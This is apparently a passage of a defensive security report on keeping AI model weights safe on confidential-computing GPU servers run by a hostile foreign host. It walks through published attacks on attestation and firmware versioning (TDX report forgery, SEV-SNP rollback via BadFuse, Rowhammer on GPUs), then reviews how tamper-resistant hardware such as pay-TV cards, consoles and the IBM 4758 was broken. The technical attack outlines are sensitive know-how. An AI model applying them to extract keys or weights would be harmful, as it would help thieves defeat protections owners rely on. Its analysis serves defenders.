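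Even a perfect connection between GPU and virtual machine would do little to protect the developer on the campus. It would stop an attacker that has to borrow a report because it owns no suitable GPU, but the host already has eight genuine B200s on the developer's list. With a forged processor report, the host could run its own software where the CVM should be, connect it to those GPUs, and collect reports that are accurate about everything except the missing TEE.

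### From a forged report to the 1 TB model

How the host would get the weight key depends on the processor. If the developer had chosen Intel processors with TDX, the host could use the method that Chuang and colleagues demonstrated. It would take a listed server out of service under the pretext of a repair, extract the certified key, and use a forged report to get the weight key from the broker. The B200 benchmark suggested that a single processor core can handle about 10 GB of encrypted data per second, so decrypting the 1 TB file on the host's disks would take around 100 seconds if the disks could read that fast. The whole operation could take less time than an ordinary hardware repair.

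The approved model might never start on that server. The host would not need to read the GPU's memory, so the firewall, the sealed package and the plaintext in HBM would be irrelevant.

WireTap's researchers carried out a very similar attack on a small scale. Secret Network is a blockchain whose computers share one master secret, which the network sends only to machines that pass SGX attestation. The researchers joined its test network with a forged report and received the secret. The developer's key broker also releases secrets only to machines that pass attestation, but its policy is stricter. Its list of approved chips would have stopped an outsider with a second-hand server, and Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists for chips in physically secure places. But the attacker has the approved chips on the campus.

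The forgery is harder on AMD processors, which the example policy assumes. On Zen 1 to Zen 3, the host could use voltage glitching. On Zen 5, TEE.fail did not extract the attestation key, but the host may be able to get the weight key without forging anything. During a normal release, the broker's reply, encrypted with the CVM's single-use public key, crosses the host's network, so the host can keep a copy. If the keys are elliptic-curve keys, the CVM has to multiply a point by its private key to decrypt the reply, and the host can follow this kind of calculation with an interposer.

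Chuang and colleagues have demonstrated both halves of this route, on different machines. They extracted a private key of this type from a Secret Network program in an SGX enclave, which gave them the network's master secret without any attestation key. They also extracted signing keys from a CVM on the Zen 5 server. Nobody has publicly combined the two against a key broker, and a single-use key gives the host only a brief chance to record the calculation. If the combined attack worked, no improvement in attestation would reveal the theft, because every report the developer received would correctly show a server on the list, with current firmware, running the approved image.

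The Ritual engineer argues that an interposer attack is hard to keep secret in a large American cloud because it requires several people, who might leave traces or talk. On the foreign campus, a state can assign the attack to people it trusts.

Chuang and colleagues point out that blockchain projects, which many of these attacks targeted, use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator. BuilderNet, for example, uses TDX to assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. The researchers showed that a malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and profit, undetected, from seeing other people's transactions early. A developer that puts its weights on a foreign host's servers relies on TEEs in the same way.

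### What nobody has shown in public

No published attack has read the HBM of a data-center GPU while it was running in confidential mode. The closest work from 2026 uses Rowhammer, a technique that reads some rows of memory so often that bits in neighboring rows flip. *GPUBreach* (2026) used it to gain full read and write access to the memory of a desktop or workstation GPU. The attack then recovered another program's secret keys in 44 of 1,000 attempts. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes two similar attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge. The GeForge researchers took over the host computer through an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and both attacks could reportedly do the same through the RTX 6000, a workstation card.

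These attacks do not directly apply to the campus. The attackers ran their own programs on the GPU, whereas on the campus the CVM decides what the GPU runs and customers send only prompts. The cards they attacked also use a different kind of memory from the B200's.

However, the low success rate in *GPUBreach* should not reassure a developer. The keys stayed in GPU memory for about 0.6 milliseconds, while copying the whole memory took more than ten seconds, so the attacker had to guess where and when to look. Weights, by contrast, stay in place for as long as the service runs. If an attacker gained the same access to a B200, copying its 125 GB share of the model at a similar speed would take about half a minute.

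Reading weights from the processor's side is more plausible. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights through ciphertext side channels, the type of leak shown in the toy example. In the running example, the processor handles the weights only while they load, so someone observing its memory would see much less.

Nobody has publicly demonstrated the full attack on a large commercial model, from the interposer to a working copy of the weights. On Intel processors, researchers have already forged the reports and passed NVIDIA's attestation, and the remaining steps are mostly ordinary engineering. On AMD's newest processors, someone would still have to show that an interposer can capture a single-use key during the one brief calculation that uses it. University groups publish such results, but a state that had stolen a model this way would have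 good reason to keep it secret.

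## Can a host run outdated firmware while appearing up to date?

A host could run outdated firmware while appearing up to date on AMD's earliest processors with encrypted virtual machines. Researchers showed in 2026 that a host can also do this on Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP, using software alone. Nobody has publicly demonstrated the same on later AMD generations, but a host can still openly refuse to install a fix.

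The developer depends on the host for every security fix, because the host installs the firmware. AMD sends fixed firmware to the companies that build servers, and each company packages it as an update for its own machines. The host then loads the update, often through the baseboard management controller. When AMD (2026) announced fixes for its EPYC server processors in February, it told customers to get the update from their server makers. One of the flaws being fixed could let a privileged attacker switch on a debug interface inside the chip.

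Patch withholding leaves a known flaw in the machine, but the attestation report still gives the true, old version. In a rollback, the host reinstalls flawed firmware. Rollback is dangerous when the host can also forge the version in the report, because the developer then believes the machine is up to date.

Outdated firmware can expose the weights even if the host never opens the server. *Fabricked* (2026) describes how a host can misdirect some of an AMD processor's writes during startup, which corrupts the table of page owners that SEV-SNP relies on. The host can then forge the attestation report and run a CVM in debug mode, which lets the host read the CVM's memory. A host that withheld the fix for a flaw like this would not need an interposer to read the weights.

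### A key that never changed

AMD's first EPYC processors, called Naples, signed with an endorsement key derived from a secret fixed in the chip. The key stayed the same for the life of the processor. The firmware reported its own version number, and a customer could only set a minimum version and trust the reported number.

In *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019) found a flaw in how AMD's Secure Processor checked firmware signatures and used it to run their own code on the processor. AMD had already fixed the flaw, but the chip's permanent startup program accepted any firmware version AMD had signed, so a host could reinstall the flawed one. The researchers extracted the endorsement keys of three processors and used them to produce valid signatures.

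A host with such a key could forge its firmware version number along with the rest of its evidence. Installing the fix afterward didn't help, because the stolen key remained valid. With a key from any chip, even one in a different server, an administrator could pose as the destination for a virtual machine moving between servers and receive its memory from a fully patched machine.

AMD told Buhren and colleagues that it could revoke its firmware signing key by changing fuses, tiny switches in the chip that can be set only once. The researchers checked ten firmware images from five motherboard makers and found no sign that AMD had done so. Revocation would have prevented further rollbacks, but endorsement keys already extracted would have kept working. The researchers therefore proposed deriving the endorsement key from both the chip's secret and the firmware versions, so that each version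 would have its own key.

### One hash for each version

SEV-SNP works on this principle. AMD promised in its 2020 white paper that "a given TCB version cannot fake being a newer TCB".

Each chip has a root secret, R, which only the permanent startup program is supposed to read. Each piece of firmware has a security version number, v, between 0 and 255, which AMD raises when it fixes a security flaw. The startup program hashes the root secret repeatedly and gives the firmware only the result:

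Tᵥ = H(H(… H(R) …)), with H applied 255 − v times

The firmware derives its signing key from Tᵥ. Newer firmware has a higher version number, so its Tᵥ has gone through fewer hashes. It can work out the keys of older versions by hashing its Tᵥ further, which does no harm. Older firmware can't work out the keys of newer versions, because it would have to reverse a hash, which is practically impossible.

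As a small example of the effect, suppose the highest version number is 4, the root secret is 4821, and the "hash" of a number is the remainder after dividing its square by 8633.

| Firmware version | Times hashed | Value the firmware receives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4821 |
| 3 | 1 | 2005 |
| 2 | 2 | 5680 |
| 1 | 3 | 879 |
| 0 | 4 | 4304 |

The developer requires version 3 because version 2 has a known flaw. The host reinstalls version 2, exploits the flaw and finds that version's secret, 5680. Squaring 5680 modulo 8633 gives 879, which would let the host sign as version 1. To sign as version 3, it needs 2005, which it has to find by trial. That takes a moment with four digits, but the real secret has 256 bits, so there would be 2²⁵⁶ possibilities.

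AMD repeats this process for each component that it can update, and the final key depends on all of their versions. Because AMD knows each chip's secret, it can calculate the same keys and certify them. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes an online service that issues a certificate for one chip at one combination of versions. Customers can request certificates for old versions too, so a valid certificate doesn't show that the firmware is current, and the developer has to set the minimum version it will accept.

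The example policy for the 1 TB model requires SEV-SNP firmware 1.55 or later, which covers only one of these components. A complete minimum must specify four security version numbers on Milan and on the next generation, Genoa, and five on Turin, the generation after that. The other numbers cover the Secure Processor's startup code and operating system, and the processor's microcode, the updatable instructions that control its cores. Flaws in these components can be just as serious. For example, AMD had to fix a fault in how its processors checked microcode signatures, which could let an administrator load malicious microcode.

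Each attestation report also gives several sets of version numbers. Asad and colleagues explain that the current version is the one running, while the reported version is the one whose key signed the report. The reported version can lag behind the current one for a while after an update. The committed version is the oldest one the machine can roll back to. The developer should apply its minimum to the reported version, because that is the one the signature proves.

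It should also apply the minimum to the committed version. The host issues the commit command, according to *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation* in the Linux kernel documentation. A host that never issues it can still roll back to an earlier version. AMD also allows the host to replace the SEV-SNP firmware while the server is running, so a host might pass the check, wait until the weights are loaded and then return to a flawed version. A committed version at or above the minimum should prevent this.

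### BadFuse

The whole scheme depends on the root secret. Anyone who knows 4821 in the small example can calculate every other value in the table and sign as any version. Buhren and Krachenfels had already recovered such secrets by lowering a chip's voltage, which required access to the motherboard. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, released in May 2026, recovered the secret from Milan without physical access.

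The first of the attack's two stages, MilanLaunchy, exploits a flaw in how Milan's permanent startup program decrypts firmware. AMD had disclosed the flaw in 2021 without giving technical details. By installing old firmware, the researchers could run their own code on the Secure Processor. Versioned keys should make this harmless to anyone who requires current firmware, because code running at an old version receives only that version's key.

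BadFuse, the second stage, removes that protection by extracting the root secret from the chip's fuses. AMD had blocked firmware from reading those fuses but not from writing to them, and the researchers found two independent ways to recover the complete secret using write access. They could then forge a report for any firmware version.

The researchers ran the attack on EPYC 7413 processors and changed the firmware through the server's management controller. An administrator with remote access to that controller could do the same, and confidential computing exists mainly to keep out this type of attacker. The researchers also published their code, so a host wouldn't have to rediscover the method.

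Raising the minimum firmware version doesn't help against a host that has the root secret, because the host can calculate the key for the new minimum as well. AMD's certificate service accepts requests for version numbers higher than any released firmware, so that customers can prepare for updates. The host could therefore get certificates for its forged reports before the firmware they claim to run is released.

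The researchers reported MilanLaunchy to AMD in January 2026 and BadFuse in April. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), published on May 12, calls MilanLaunchy a "legacy attack" that AMD mitigated in 2021, and says it isn't possible on firmware from that mitigation onward. AMD replied to the BadFuse report that an internal expert saw no need for action, because the attack depends on MilanLaunchy, which uses a flaw AMD had already disclosed.

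This reply is reasonable for a company that runs its own servers and wants to keep intruders out, since such a company will have installed the 2021 firmware. It doesn't apply to a hostile host, which can reinstall firmware from before the fix because Milan's startup program cannot refuse the old version. AMD designed SEV-SNP's versioned keys to defend against this rollback, but BadFuse defeats them.

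The result applies to Milan, AMD's Zen 3 design. The researchers did not show that the later generations, Genoa and Turin, have the same weakness in their fuses. They also point out that AMD publishes nothing about how its chips protect the root secret, so outsiders can't confirm that these later chips are safe.

### Chips that nobody can repair

AMD can't change the startup program in a Milan chip after manufacture, and an update can't reliably make up for the missing fuse protection if the host can remove it. The researchers' proposed fixes are mostly for new chips. A designer could block writes to the fuses that hold the secret, or mix a hash of the firmware's contents into the key instead of only its version number. Hashing the contents would stop modified firmware from getting the right key, but it would end AMD's support for planned rollbacks and prevent several releases from sharing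 one security version number.

For chips already in use, the developer can refuse the whole generation. AMD gives Milan, Genoa and Turin separate root certificates, so the verifier can reject Milan and still accept Genoa and Turin. A host with Milan's root secret can forge the contents of a report, but it can't make a Milan chip's certificate lead to the Genoa root. Condition 2 of the example policy should therefore name the generations it accepts.

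This is little burden for the developer on the servers that hold the 1 TB model, because processors paired with B200s are generally newer than Milan. But if a verifier or key broker ran in a CVM on an older Milan server elsewhere on the campus, the host could attack that CVM without touching the newer machines. The same rule therefore has to apply to every server that handles the weight key.

A developer that relies on another company's verifier should check how that verifier treats Milan. AMD's bulletin lists the firmware versions that block MilanLaunchy but does not mention revoking certificates. A developer could copy Intel's rule for old products. Once a processor passes the end of its servicing life, Intel stops looking for flaws in it, and after Intel's next round of security updates the processor can no longer get a positive attestation result. For a chip with an unfixable flaw, the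 developer can set its own cutoff date, and for weights this valuable the cutoff should be immediate.

### How Intel and NVIDIA judge firmware

Intel publishes a signed list of its security updates and the versions it considers insecure. According to Fortanix, Intel issues a new list with every security update, and verifiers compare a machine's versions with it. A machine can therefore become outdated even though nothing on it has changed. Intel expresses the result as a status, and the right-hand column below gives a reasonable response to each status for a developer whose weights are at risk.

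| Status | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| UpToDate | Latest updates, and no known advisory applies | Release the key if the other checks pass |
| SWHardeningNeeded | Latest updates, but software inside the TEE must work around a flaw | Release only to an image that contains the workaround |
| ConfigurationNeeded | Latest updates, but the hardware settings leave a flaw open | Refuse until the host changes the settings |
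| ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded | Both of the above | Refuse until the host and the image are both fixed |
| OutOfDate | Updates are missing | Refuse, at the latest after a deadline |
| Revoked | Intel has invalidated the machine's keys | Always refuse |

A program that accepts any machine with a valid signature would ignore these differences, and one that accepts only UpToDate may refuse machines over flaws that the developer's image already handles. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists the action that each processor family needs after each disclosure, which helps a developer decide what to require of the host. But the status covers only updates, so the TDX report that Chuang and colleagues forged still passed as UpToDate.

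The verifier relies on NVIDIA's reference measurements for GPU firmware. Nertney also describes secure boot, which allows only NVIDIA-signed firmware to run, and a separate chip, added with Ampere, that checks whether NVIDIA has revoked the firmware.

An old firmware release still matches its reference measurement, just as an old serving image still has a valid signature, so the developer should keep a short list of approved firmware releases too. NVIDIA gives minimum versions for confidential mode, such as 97.00.C5.00 for the B200 in its August 2025 release notes. Those are the versions the mode needs to work, and the notes don't list which releases have security flaws.

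NVIDIA's protection against rollback may also be weaker than AMD's. Nertney describes a key fused into the GPU that proves its identity, but does not mention a key that changes with the firmware version. If the same key signs for every version, a host that extracted it by exploiting old firmware could sign measurements for new firmware, as on AMD's 2019 design. Revoking the old firmware would protect only GPUs whose keys had not already been extracted. Nobody has publicly extracted such a key. NVIDIA could settle whether the key changes with the firmware by publishing how its GPUs derive their signing keys.

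### A flaw published on day 0

When the host withholds a patch, the broker receives the old version number, and the developer must decide whether to keep releasing the key. If the developer refuses at once, the host can shut the service down by not patching. If the developer allows a grace period, the host has a server that passes every check during that period despite a publicly known flaw.

Suppose on day 0 AMD discloses a flaw that lets a host read a CVM's memory. The server maker releases its update on day 14, and a cooperative host needs another week to install it on every server. A hostile host has a working attack on day 25. These dates are assumptions. In the first three rows of the table, the program serving the model must renew its permission every 24 hours and erases the weights if the broker refuses.

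| Developer's rule | With a cooperative host | With a hostile host that withholds the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse old firmware from day 0 | No service from day 1 to day 14, and full service from day 21 | No service, and no chance to use the attack |
| Refuse it from day 21 | No outage | Service ends by day 22, before the attack is ready |
| Refuse it from day 45 | No outage | Attack works from day 25 until about day 46 |
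| Refuse it from day 45, with no renewal | No outage | Attack works from day 25 for as long as a server stays on |

The day-21 rule seems best only because the attack arrives on day 25. If the host had the attack on day 5, it would have more than two weeks to use it before the rule took effect, and stealing the weights could take less than an hour. Only the strict rule would then protect them, but it would interrupt service for almost two weeks even if the host were honest. The developer doesn't know how quickly the host can build an attack, and none of these rules stops a state that found the flaw before AMD did from using it before day 0.

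In the case of MilanLaunchy, AMD disclosed the flaw in November 2021, and the researchers reported the first public exploit in January 2026, more than four years later. The delay is encouraging for a developer that needs a few weeks, but the dates show only when someone published an attack. A state laboratory could have compared the fixed firmware with the old version and found the flaw much sooner.

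The last row matters because raising the minimum firmware version, like disabling a key, blocks only future starts. Without regular renewal, a host could keep one server running for months and attack it once a method was ready.

A host can also fail to update without meaning any harm, and the developer may not be able to tell this from deliberate delay. Intel's *Encountered Error*, a support note, describes machines that still fail attestation as out of date after their owners have applied the update. The fix was to install the server maker's latest BIOS and reset a setting. A hostile host could report the same problem and ask for more time, so the contract should set the update deadline and not let the host's explanations extend it.

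The developer can shorten the gap for an honest host. AMD's certificate service supplies certificates for a new firmware version before its release, so the verifier is ready on the day the host updates. Hosts can install some SEV-SNP firmware without restarting the server. The developer can also ask the host to patch a few spare servers first, so the service keeps running on those while the rest restart.

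The developer can also vary the deadline with the flaw. A bug that lets an administrator read memory or forge a report justifies refusing the key at once, while a bug that only lets the host crash the CVM gives the host no ability it didn't already have. For some flaws, the developer can check the fix directly. AMD's attestation reports include yes-or-no bits about the platform, and AMD assigned one of them to the Secure Processor flaw it fixed in December 2025. Newer reports also list which fixes were active when the CVM started and which are active now.

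The developer could also withdraw its newest weights from the campus during the two weeks before a patch exists and serve an older model there. Customers would get worse answers, but the host would have much less to gain from an attack. A strict deadline would then cause little enough disruption for the developer to enforce it.

Whoever sets the minimum firmware version decides whether to keep accepting an old one. A local custodian under pressure to keep government services running would tend to accept it, which gives the developer another reason to run its own verifier. Intel notes that any party can verify a TDX report and decide which checks to make, including the required update level. Google says in a security review of TDX that customers can delegate the verification but must remain responsible for the decision.

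## How well has tamper-resistant hardware held out against its owners?

Pay-television companies, console makers and banks have all placed devices containing secrets where people might try to extract them. Attackers beat most of these devices, some within months and with less than $1,000 of equipment. But nobody publicly broke the startup code of Microsoft's Xbox One for twelve years, and in 2001 there was no known way to open the IBM 4758, a security module for banks, without destroying its keys.

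The security researcher Ross Anderson said in a talk that tamper resistance is difficult because engineers use it where the parties distrust each other. Anderson and Kuhn (1996), in *Tamper Resistance*, borrow a ranking of attackers from IBM engineers that runs from clever outsiders through knowledgeable insiders to funded organizations, which can assemble teams of specialists with the best tools. They argue that the critical question is whether the attacker can get unsupervised access. A service engineer could defeat one early bank module by disabling its alarm on one visit and taking the keys on the next, but banks could tolerate this because they watched the computer room. Pay-TV subscribers have unsupervised access because they take the card home, and a foreign host has it because it owns the computer room.

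### Pay-television smart cards

A pay-TV company broadcasts the same scrambled signal to everyone, and a smart card in each subscriber's decoder holds the keys that unscramble it. On some early systems, the company enabled every channel on a new card and then broadcast signals that switched off the ones the subscriber hadn't paid for. The card needed an outside voltage to store that change, so subscribers covered the voltage contact with tape, cancelled their subscriptions and kept watching.

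Card makers moved the voltage supply inside the chip, so attackers began attacking the chip itself. Anderson and Kuhn describe scraping away the plastic and dissolving the resin underneath with fuming nitric acid, which leaves a working chip that can be probed. The tools cost $30 at a pharmacy, and several undergraduates had reported success.

Attackers could also leave the chip closed and briefly disturb its power or clock, a technique called glitching, which makes the processor execute a wrong instruction. Cards typically send an answer one byte at a time while counting down the bytes that remain. If the glitch corrupts the countdown, the card goes on to send the rest of its memory, which may include the keys. The best-equipped pirates used a focused ion beam, a machine that cuts and redraws the wiring on a chip. It cost several million dollars, but they could rent time on one.

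Kuhn's *Attacks on Pay-TV* also shows several finished products that pirates sold to defeat the British broadcaster BSkyB's system, including one in which a separate processor took over from the card's own. A broadcaster can recover from such a break by sending out new cards, because the old keys won't unscramble new programs, but a developer has no similar way to recover from leaked weights.

### A processor with encrypted memory

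The replacement processor, a Dallas Semiconductor DS5002FP, resembles today's confidential computing hardware more closely than the cards do. It kept a secret key on the chip, encrypted everything it stored in outside memory, and could erase the key when an alarm went off. A European signals security agency had described the series as the most secure processors on general sale. Kuhn broke it in a student laboratory in under three months, using an ordinary PC, a circuit that cost less than $100 and a test clip that cost about $200.

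The chip encrypted data one byte at a time. Kuhn fed it arbitrary encrypted instructions and watched for the one that sends a chosen byte to an output port. The first two bytes of that instruction have 65,536 possible encryptions, and at more than 300 tries a second, the search took less than four minutes. Trying all 256 values of the third byte then gave the complete decryption table for one memory address. Later addresses typically took fewer than 2,500 tries each. After mapping enough addresses, Kuhn could write an encrypted program that made the chip output its whole memory.

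The same search would fail against the 16-byte blocks of AMD's and Intel's memory encryption. But Anderson and Kuhn stress that the attack didn't depend on the quality of the cipher. The 2025 attacks on server memory didn't depend on it either.

### The first Xbox

Microsoft's Xbox, launched in November 2001, had a 512-byte program hidden in one of its chips. The program used a 128-bit key to decrypt the next program in the startup sequence. An ordinary memory chip held a decoy with a false key and a false algorithm. In *Keeping Secrets in Hardware*, Huang (2002) describes discovering the decoy when he overwrote part of it and the console still started as usual.

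Huang, then at MIT, decided that opening the chip would be too difficult, expensive and slow. Tapping the main memory would have meant recording at least 128 wires. However, the hidden program travelled to the processor over a link with only ten signals, which Microsoft had left unencrypted, relying on its speed for protection. Huang soldered a custom board to the link, recorded the traffic and tried each 16-byte stretch as the key until one decrypted the next program properly. The board cost about $50, and the work took three weeks of spare time.

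Every Xbox contained the same key, so this one recording exposed the key for all of them. Huang soon learned of a way around the key. The hidden program ran some unencrypted setup commands before it checked anything, and altering those commands could make the console skip the decryption.

Huang acknowledged that encrypting a fast link adds delay, uses power and reduces reliability. NVIDIA made a similar trade-off when it left NVLink unencrypted on Hopper, although a tap on NVLink would have to record much faster signals.

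### The PlayStation 3

Sony's PlayStation 3, launched in November 2006, ran only programs that Sony had signed. The private key never left Sony, so owners could not find it by taking the console apart. Engadget's *Hackers obtain PS3 private cryptography key due to epic programming fail* (2010) reported that Sony had until then forced owners who wanted to break in to go back to older firmware.

In December 2010, the hacker group fail0verflow presented a way to calculate the key, in bushing, marcan and colleagues (2010), *Console Hacking 2010*. ECDSA needs a fresh secret number k for every signature, but Grieu and Desperrier (2011) explain that Sony's software had used the same one several times. Two signatures s₁ and s₂, on messages with hashes h₁ and h₂, then share k and r, and subtracting one from the other removes the private key d:

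k = (h₁ − h₂)(s₁ − s₂)⁻¹ mod n

The private key then follows from k and one signature, as in the TEE.fail attack.

If n = 23 and r = 4, with hashes 10 and 17 and signatures 3 and 9, then h₁ − h₂ is 16 and s₁ − s₂ is 17, both modulo 23. The inverse of 17 is 19, so k = 16 × 19 = 304 ≡ 5. The private key is r⁻¹(s₁·k − h₁) = 6 × (3 × 5 − 10) = 30 ≡ 7. Anyone with the two signatures can do this calculation without opening a console.

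Four days after the presentation, another hacker published the console's root key, which let anyone sign programs as Sony, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011).

### The Nintendo Switch

The Nintendo Switch went on sale in March 2017 with an NVIDIA Tegra X1 chip. In April 2018, The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018) reported that the researcher Kate Temkin had released code that took over the console during startup. The flaw affected every Switch then on sale, according to Silicon Republic's *Researcher finds ‘unpatchable’ vulnerability in Nintendo Switch consoles* (2018).

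Temkin had found a coding mistake in the chip's permanent startup program. According to Cyber Defense Magazine, NVIDIA could make small corrections to this program in the factory but not afterward, so consoles already sold stayed vulnerable. The flaw was in all of NVIDIA's Tegra chips before the T186. Nintendo's Wii had a similar problem on a larger scale. Bushing and colleagues counted 30 million consoles with vulnerable startup code, out of 73 million.

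### The Xbox One

Microsoft launched the Xbox One in November 2013, and this time its engineers assumed that the owner would attack the hardware. Chen (2019), in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, explains that the design distrusts everything the processor reads from outside, including main memory. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) compares the task to building a nuclear shelter on hostile territory while letting anyone with the right key enter easily. Microsoft's Weston (2018), in the slides *Hardening With Hardware*, quotes an old security rule that a computer is no longer yours if an attacker has unrestricted physical access to it, and adds that "we aspire to do more."

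The Xbox One's operating system, hypervisor and firmware were protected separately, with keys that changed from version to version. Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026) explains that breaking one version therefore didn't let an attacker decrypt the next. Only the startup program in the console's AMD-built chip could not change. AMD's versioned keys for SEV-SNP also depend on one fixed component, the root secret that researchers extracted from Milan processors.

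Markus Gaasedelen broke the Xbox One's startup program and presented the attack, called Bliss, at a security conference in early 2026. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, quotes a report that Gaasedelen couldn't see inside the console and had to develop new tools to study it. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One*, a brief voltage drop early in startup makes the security processor skip the step that turns on memory protection. A second drop disrupts the copying of a data header, which lets the attacker's data run as a program.

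Each voltage drop works about once in a hundred attempts, so both work together about once in 10,000. Finding the right timing can take millions of restarts. At one second per restart, a million would take almost twelve days. A hobbyist could wait that long, and a laboratory could shorten the search by running many consoles at once. An attacker who succeeds gains control before any signature check and can decrypt all the firmware, and Microsoft can't patch the flaw.

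TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) describes Bliss as limited to the original model and impractical for wide use, and Weston's slides list glitch protection in the later Xbox One X. The console also lasted so long partly because demand for a hack was weak. Microsoft lets owners run their own programs in a developer mode, which removes one common reason to break a console.

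By contrast, the PlayStation 5, launched in 2020, was compromised through software. TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026) reported in September that the Relapse exploit jailbreaks a console in less than a minute on all but the newest firmware. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* described an alleged leak of the keys that Sony burned into the chip. The keys would let attackers study the startup code, and Sony can't change them on consoles already sold.

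### Modules that erase their keys

A hardware security module is a small sealed computer that stores keys and performs cryptography with them. Early ones cut the power when someone opened the lid, so attackers drilled through the casing. Makers then embedded the circuits in epoxy, but someone alone with the device for a few minutes could scrape the epoxy away and attach a probe.

The IBM 4758, a card costing about $4,000, detects attempts to scrape away its protective filling. The University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* describes a plastic sheet around the electronics that carries four overlapping zigzag patterns of conducting material. The sheet sits in a chemically similar filling, so the conductors are hard to find, and removing the filling will probably break one. If one breaks, the card erases its keys. Batteries keep the detection running when the computer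 is off.

Memory below about −20 °C keeps its contents for many minutes after the power is cut, so the 4758 defends against cold boot attacks by erasing its keys when the temperature starts to fall. It also has a radiation sensor, because X-rays can make memory retain its contents in much the same way. Shielding and a power filter reduce what an eavesdropper can learn from its emissions.

The 4758 was the first device to reach level 4, the highest level of FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. A level 4 module must detect cutting, drilling, milling, grinding or dissolving of its protective envelope from any direction and immediately erase its unencrypted keys. It must also react to voltages and temperatures outside its normal range, or pass tests showing that they don't expose the keys.

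These physical tests don't cover whether the application inside will give up keys in response to valid commands. In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge used such commands to attack the card through IBM's banking software, the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA). The CCA lets a user export a key only after encrypting it with another key that the card holds. Bond and Clayton created an export key whose value they could work out.

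The CCA builds keys by combining separate parts with exclusive-or, so that no single officer knows the whole key. A user with limited permissions could combine one unknown part with 16,384 known values, which produced 16,384 related keys, and have the card encrypt a zero under each. The keys followed DES, an old cipher with 56-bit keys. Finding any one of the related keys was enough, because it revealed the unknown part, so the average search was much shorter than for a single key:

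2⁵⁶ ÷ 2¹⁴ = 2⁴² ≈ 4.4 trillion tries

The first search typically took a programmable circuit board about 25 hours. Bond and Clayton used the result in a second, similar search for the export key, which they had built from two identical halves so that it was no stronger than single DES. The card then exported its other keys encrypted under that key. Issuing the commands took about twenty minutes of access to the card, according to the University of Cambridge, and the board cost $995, according to a notice that Levy relayed to the Bugtraq mailing list. Clayton and Bond (2003) carried out the attack on a 4758 in a simulated bank, aiming at the key from which a bank calculates customers' PINs. The casing stayed intact, so nothing triggered the card to erase its contents.

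The minimal loader that Pattern Labs and Anthropic designed is meant to leave a hostile host few routes of this kind.

### Weapon locks and buried sensors

Anderson and Kuhn found the strongest protections in the nuclear field, where designers expect to face hostile states. Large American warheads have code locks deep inside them and mechanisms that wreck the weapon if a thief interferes. Tests on a control device showed that chip fragments 1 millimeter across survived its self-destruction, so engineers split each key into two parts and stored them more than 1 millimeter apart. For small, simple weapons, the designers didn't think a lock alone could keep out a capable opponent, so they added sensing containers. Soldiers also guard all of these weapons.

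Anderson and Kuhn knew of only two packages meant to resist a state with unsupervised access. One, for missile sensors under the SALT II arms treaty, never entered service. The other protected seismic sensors used to verify nuclear test bans. Engineers sealed these sensors in steel tubes, lowered them into drill holes and filled the holes with concrete, so the seismometers would probably detect any digging. Random inspections provided a further check.

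### The cases side by side

| Device | What it protected | How long it held | Who broke it | How |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay-TV cards, 1990s | Keys that unscramble channels | Attackers broke them routinely | Pirates, hobbyists, students | Taped contacts, acid and probes, glitches |
| Dallas DS5002FP | The key to its encrypted memory | Under three months of work | Kuhn | Trial instructions |
| Xbox, 2001 | A startup key shared by all consoles | About 6 months | Huang | A $50 tap on an internal link |
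| PlayStation 3, 2006 | Sony's signing key | About 4 years | fail0verflow | Sony's reuse of a secret number |
| Nintendo Switch, 2017 | Control of startup | 13 months | Temkin | Mistake in permanent code |
| Xbox One, 2013 | Control of startup and the firmware keys | 12 years | Gaasedelen | Two voltage glitches |
| IBM 4758, casing | Bank keys | No known attack by November 2001 | Nobody | |
| IBM 4758, banking software | Bank keys | Until 2001 | Bond and Clayton | Valid commands and a DES search |

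### What carries over to GPU servers

Attackers usually avoided the strongest part of the device. Huang tapped a link without opening the chip, and Bond and Clayton never touched the casing. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024), in *SoK*, complain that research on circuit-board tampering often cites game consoles as motivation but rarely discusses implementation errors and security architecture. Their complaint applies here, since attackers defeated Sony, NVIDIA and IBM by exploiting mistakes in code or protocol. The difficulty of reading HBM inside a sealed package is therefore only limited reassurance for a developer.

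Console makers also have a defense that isn't available for weights. They mainly want to stop owners from running unapproved programs. Huang recommended digital signatures for this, since the console then needs only a public key and it doesn't matter if the owner reads everything inside it. But a GPU must hold the weights to compute with them, and attestation requires a private key inside each chip.

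Anderson and Kuhn advise designing systems so that attackers can open a moderate number of devices without causing a disaster, but on the campus, opening one server is enough to cause one. Modern processors do have a separate attestation key in each chip, unlike the first Xbox, which used a shared secret. However, a method that works on one chip generally works on every chip of that type. A state that develops such a method could use it on each new AI model its campus receives, or share it with an ally that hosts the same servers.

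A state can also spend far more than the attackers in the table. In the 1990s, a Cambridge laboratory reverse-engineered Intel's 80386 processor in two weeks. That chip had about 275,000 transistors and the B200 has 208 billion, so reverse-engineering a B200 would be a far larger job. But the cheap attacks in the table didn't require reverse-engineering the chip. Barr's *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (2026) describes people with little expertise using AI tools to decompile games and work around console restrictions. This suggests that the software part of such attacks is getting easier for everyone, though the soldering has changed less.

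### How long does the secret have to last?

A chip only has to resist attack until newer models overtake the one it protects. That period starts when the attacker first gets a chip of that type, which may be long before the developer sends the model.

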